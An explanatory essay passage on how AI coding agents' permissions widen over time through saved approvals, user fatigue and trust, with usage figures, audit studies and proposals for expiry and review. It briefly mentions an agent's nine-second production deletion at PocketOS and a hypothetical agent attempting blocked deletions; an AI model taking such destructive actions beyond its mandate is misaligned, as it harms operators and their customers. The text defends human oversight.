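How much a standing permission allows depends first on which commands it matches. Suppose a developer approves "python report.py" and chooses not to be asked again. The harness might save a rule that matches only that exact command, or one that matches every command beginning with "python". The broader rule lets the agent run any Python program it can write, which is close to permission to run anything. Even under the exact rule, what the command does can change if the agent is able to edit report.py.

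Barbaste and colleagues list "syntax-aware command permissioning" among the recurring patterns in the harnesses they studied. A harness that checks a command's structure can, for example, detect a second command joined to an approved one.

An approval kept only for the current session disappears when the session ends, but one that the harness saves in a project's files can pass to colleagues who download the project, a danger that Joshi also described. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, explain that configuration files in code repositories can record an agent's permissions. They searched GitHub in October 2025 and found about 141,000 matches for Claude Code's configuration folder, though many of those files may contain no permissions.

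Saved approvals can last longer than the user expects. The broad rules that Claude Code's auto mode ignores stay in the settings file, and Anthropic notes that they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Codex now includes an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings, according to Barbaste and colleagues. If those settings include saved approvals, the approvals a developer gave in Claude Code could carry over to Codex.

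Anthropic's figures for June 2026 are the most direct evidence that users widen access in this way. Of active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 49.5% had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. Its wording does not make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost anything, or only of those with a rule, in which case about half did.

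The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Creep would produce this pattern. A rule stays in place until somebody deletes it, so the number of people with one rises even if nobody becomes less careful. A change in who uses the product could also contribute. Anthropic published the figures to promote auto mode and did not report how often users delete their rules.

It also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

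### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's early 2026 usage study examined how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let all actions run without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

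Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, puts the rate at 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions and around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that, as people gain experience, they tend to move from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when they see a need.

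This explanation is plausible, and it counts against the view that experienced users have simply stopped paying attention. But these users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. Many interruptions probably have little to do with safety. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, people stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested.

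An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which is often soon enough to stop a bad edit, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A user who replaces approval with interruption therefore loses most control over fast, permanent actions, while keeping some over slow, reversible work.

The study is better evidence that users grow more trusting than that their permissions accumulate. Users can choose automatic approval for one session and drop it in the next, so a higher rate of automatic approval does not mean that they are keeping old permissions. People who dislike the product also tend to leave, so those with hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

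### Two well-known figures and their origins

Parkinson and colleagues claim that least privilege is rare. They cite two figures mentioned earlier: 99.8% of GitHub workflows were over-privileged, and cloud identities used 1% of their permissions. These figures show that unused access is common, but not that it built up gradually.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 447,238 workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs when, for example, someone proposes a change to a project. At the time, GitHub let every workflow write to its repository unless a developer changed the permissions. Only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, contained any permission setting, and the rest had the default.

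The figure therefore measures how seldom people narrow a broad default. It probably also overstates how many workflows had more access than they needed. Koishybayev and colleagues assumed that automated jobs rarely need to change code. But they found the repositories through records of automated activity, and they describe their data as covering cases where changing the repository is an expected effect, so some of those workflows presumably needed write permission. The data end in July 2021, so they cannot show what GitHub users do today.

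In projects hosted on GitLab, a competing site, an automated job could not write to the code until a developer set up a key and passed it to the job. On GitHub, jobs could write by default, and almost no developers reduced that access.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a blog post by Microsoft (2023) for the 1% figure, which comes from the company's 2023 report. The figure refers to identities, which are accounts belonging to a person, a program or a machine. Microsoft based the report on more than 500 risk assessments of cloud systems, but does not explain how it chose the customers or calculated the average. The report also promotes Microsoft's own product for finding and removing excess permissions, so the company had an interest in a striking number.

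More than 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. If the 1% is a simple average over all identities, the active ones used about 2.5% of theirs. Over half of the identities had access to everything, which suggests that many had too much from the start. The best hint of creep is that more than 80% of the accounts belonging to programs were inactive, twice the share in 2021. Many of these accounts probably remained after they were no longer needed, though a different mix of customers could also explain part of the increase.

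Other estimates agree that most permissions go unused. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and the 2024 report gives a figure of 2%. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* cites an estimate of 5.3% by Permiso, another security company. These companies measured different customers in different ways, so the rise from 1% to 2% does not show that organisations have become more careful.

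Dark Reading attributes much of the excess access to people requesting every permission an account might ever use, so that nobody has to come back and ask for more. People therefore grant too much at the start for the same reason they widen access later, which is to avoid the next interruption.

### Minutes every day against a rare loss

Widening access can be reasonable for the person who does it even when it is bad overall. The following invented figures illustrate how.

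Suppose narrow permissions make a developer lose six minutes a day to blocked commands, prompts and requests for access. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours a day over five days, so the loss is 2.5% of that time. Over a year of 220 working days, it adds up to 22 hours, which costs the company $2,200 at $100 an hour.

Suppose broad access adds a 0.5% chance each year of a serious deletion, which would do $200,000 of damage to the company and $400,000 to its customers.

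| | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| Friction from narrow access | $2,200 |
| Deletion, company's share | $1,000 |
| Deletion, customers' share | $2,000 |
| Deletion, total | $3,000 |

Narrow access costs $2,200 a year and prevents $3,000 in losses, so it is worth the cost when everyone's losses count. But a company that considers only its own share of the losses saves $1,200 a year by widening access. The rest fall on others, as when the deletion at PocketOS disrupted the car-rental businesses that used its software.

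The developer's own experience favours broad access even more strongly. A developer with restricted access loses the six minutes every day, while one with broad access has about a 97.5% chance of going five years without the deletion. To a developer who has gone that long without it, the restrictions will seem unnecessary.

With these numbers, the company would prefer narrow access if it took less than about 2.7 minutes a day. Reducing that time may therefore do more good than another warning about the danger. Making the company compensate its customers would also help, because it would then count the full $3,000.

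Some evidence suggests that accountability affects how much freedom people give to AI. Wu and colleagues cite a survey by Choudhuri and others of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less autonomy for AI in work where they were responsible for the outcome. The benefits of removing friction may also be larger than in this example. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted it submit about 25% more pull requests. However, people who choose auto mode may already have been more productive, and more pull requests may not mean more useful software.

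*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with employees of two large companies to explain when employees comply with security rules. They weigh the effort of following a rule against the benefit, and will make only so much effort for the organisation's sake. Once they reach this limit, their compliance budget, they become much more likely to look for ways around the rules.

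People have a limited amount of effort to give to all security tasks combined, whichever department imposes them. A developer who has spent the morning on password resets and access forms has less patience for an agent's prompts in the afternoon. An organisation that wants people to think carefully about production access should therefore rarely ask them to approve harmless commands. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

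### What 300 clean tasks can prove

Operators also widen an agent's access because it has done well so far. For example, an operator might propose giving an agent write access to production after it has completed 300 tasks without a serious failure.

If p is the chance of a serious failure on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of 300 clean tasks in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the record gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% per task on the rate of serious failure. At that rate, an agent that does ten tasks a day would fail seriously about once every ten working days, and the record only just rules this out.

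The operator would need about 30,000 clean tasks, or 3,000 working days at ten tasks a day, to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A large company could reach that total sooner by combining the records of many agents, as long as they do similar work with similar access.

Similarity is the harder condition to meet, because widening access changes the circumstances in which the agent earned its record. If the agent had a read-only login for those 300 tasks, it could not have deleted anything. Suppose it tried to delete records in four of them and the database blocked each attempt. The operator would see no damage, but the agent would have made a serious error in 1.3% of its tasks. Before granting more access, the operator should review the blocked requests as well as the completed work.

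The agent may also have changed since its record was built, so the record may be a poor guide to its current behavior. A new model can behave differently with the same tools, and the harness around it changes quickly. When Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same harnesses one quarter apart, they had to substantially revise three of their earlier observations.

Finally, someone has to notice failures for the record to include them. A wrongly altered customer record may not come to light for months.

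### The case for earned trust

Organisations give employees more access as they prove reliable, and it would be strange to ignore the same evidence about an agent. The 1% bound is a cautious upper limit, not the most likely failure rate. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 300 clean tasks would be 1 in 302, or about 0.3%. An operator who feared that one task in 20 would go badly wrong now has good reason to expect fewer failures.

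Refusing to widen access also has drawbacks. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" to mean that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. The company benefits when people use its agents more, but its claim may still be right. An operator who never relaxes a limit wastes time on work the agent does reliably and makes people less patient with the limits that matter.

The amount of evidence an operator needs depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a failure in development takes an hour of work, at $100, to rebuild a test database. Even at the upper bound of 1%, the expected loss is $1 per task, so 300 clean tasks are plenty. For the $600,000 deletion, the same bound allows an expected loss of up to $6,000 per task. No record that a small team could collect would lower that to an acceptable level, so the operator should withhold the permission from the agent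 or make the deletion reversible.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant their agents more autonomy, and over half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. But the current levels of autonomy they reported varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, which suggests that autonomy depends more on personal preference than on the risk of the task.

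Operators who trust an agent therefore have good reason to extend the permissions it has used well to similar resources where people can undo its mistakes, but that trust is a poor reason to replace a narrow token with one that covers the whole account.

### Taking access back

An operator can keep an agent's access from widening over time by making each grant expire. According to Parkinson and colleagues, GitHub already offers one-hour tokens to programs registered with it, and each token covers only named repositories and permissions. A harness could also make remembered approvals expire when the task ends or after a week.

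Making access expire brings back some of the friction that led people to widen it. A developer with 12 standing approvals that lapse every week has to answer 12 extra prompts a week, and may approve them all without reading. A long job may also fail overnight when its token expires. One compromise is to let an approval lapse only after 30 days without use. This causes few interruptions, but a dangerous permission that the agent uses every day never expires, so the operator should set a fixed end date for permission to delete data or change production. Revoking access early does not always take effect immediately, because services may cache a token's status and finish requests that have already begun.

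Operators can also remove unused permissions in a regular review. Microsoft advises organisations to base each identity's permissions on its past activity and to grant dangerous permissions on demand for a limited time. The main drawback is that some permissions are rarely used but essential. A review based on the past 90 days of activity would remove the access needed for a yearly report or for restoring a backup. The operator can keep such permissions available on request if somebody can approve them quickly in an emergency.

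Past use is a less reliable guide to what access is needed for agents than for people, because models often choose a more powerful tool than they need. An agent may use a permission every day without needing it. Operators can check by temporarily removing the permission, as in Aletheia's tests, and seeing whether the work still succeeds.

Parkinson and colleagues propose using one audit to both add and remove permanent permissions. The audit would suggest adding a permission that the agent has borrowed in most of its recent tasks, and removing a permanent one that has gone unused. The agent's owner decides in each case. They stress that repeated use shows a need for the permission but does not show that permanent access is safe. For example, an agent that deploys software every Friday may need production access only on Fridays.

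New agents should start with read-only access. The GitHub study suggests that the default matters a great deal, since so few developers changed it, and Koishybayev and colleagues recommend a read-only default for the same reason. The drawback is that the agent stops at the first task that has to write something, and a person has to act. People will probably grant one narrow permission if doing so takes a minute, but they are more likely to grant everything at once if it takes a morning of filling in forms.

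Operators should also review access when the model, the harness or the agent's work changes. Microsoft recommends withdrawing an employee's high-risk permissions when that person changes roles, and much the same applies to an agent that moves from writing tests to managing releases. Vendors release new models so often that a full review each time would take too long, so the operator could review only the permissions to change production, delete data, read secrets and send information outside, and check the rest yearly. The reviewer needs to see the whole list each time, including grants from earlier years, because individually reasonable additions can add up to more access than anyone would have approved at once.
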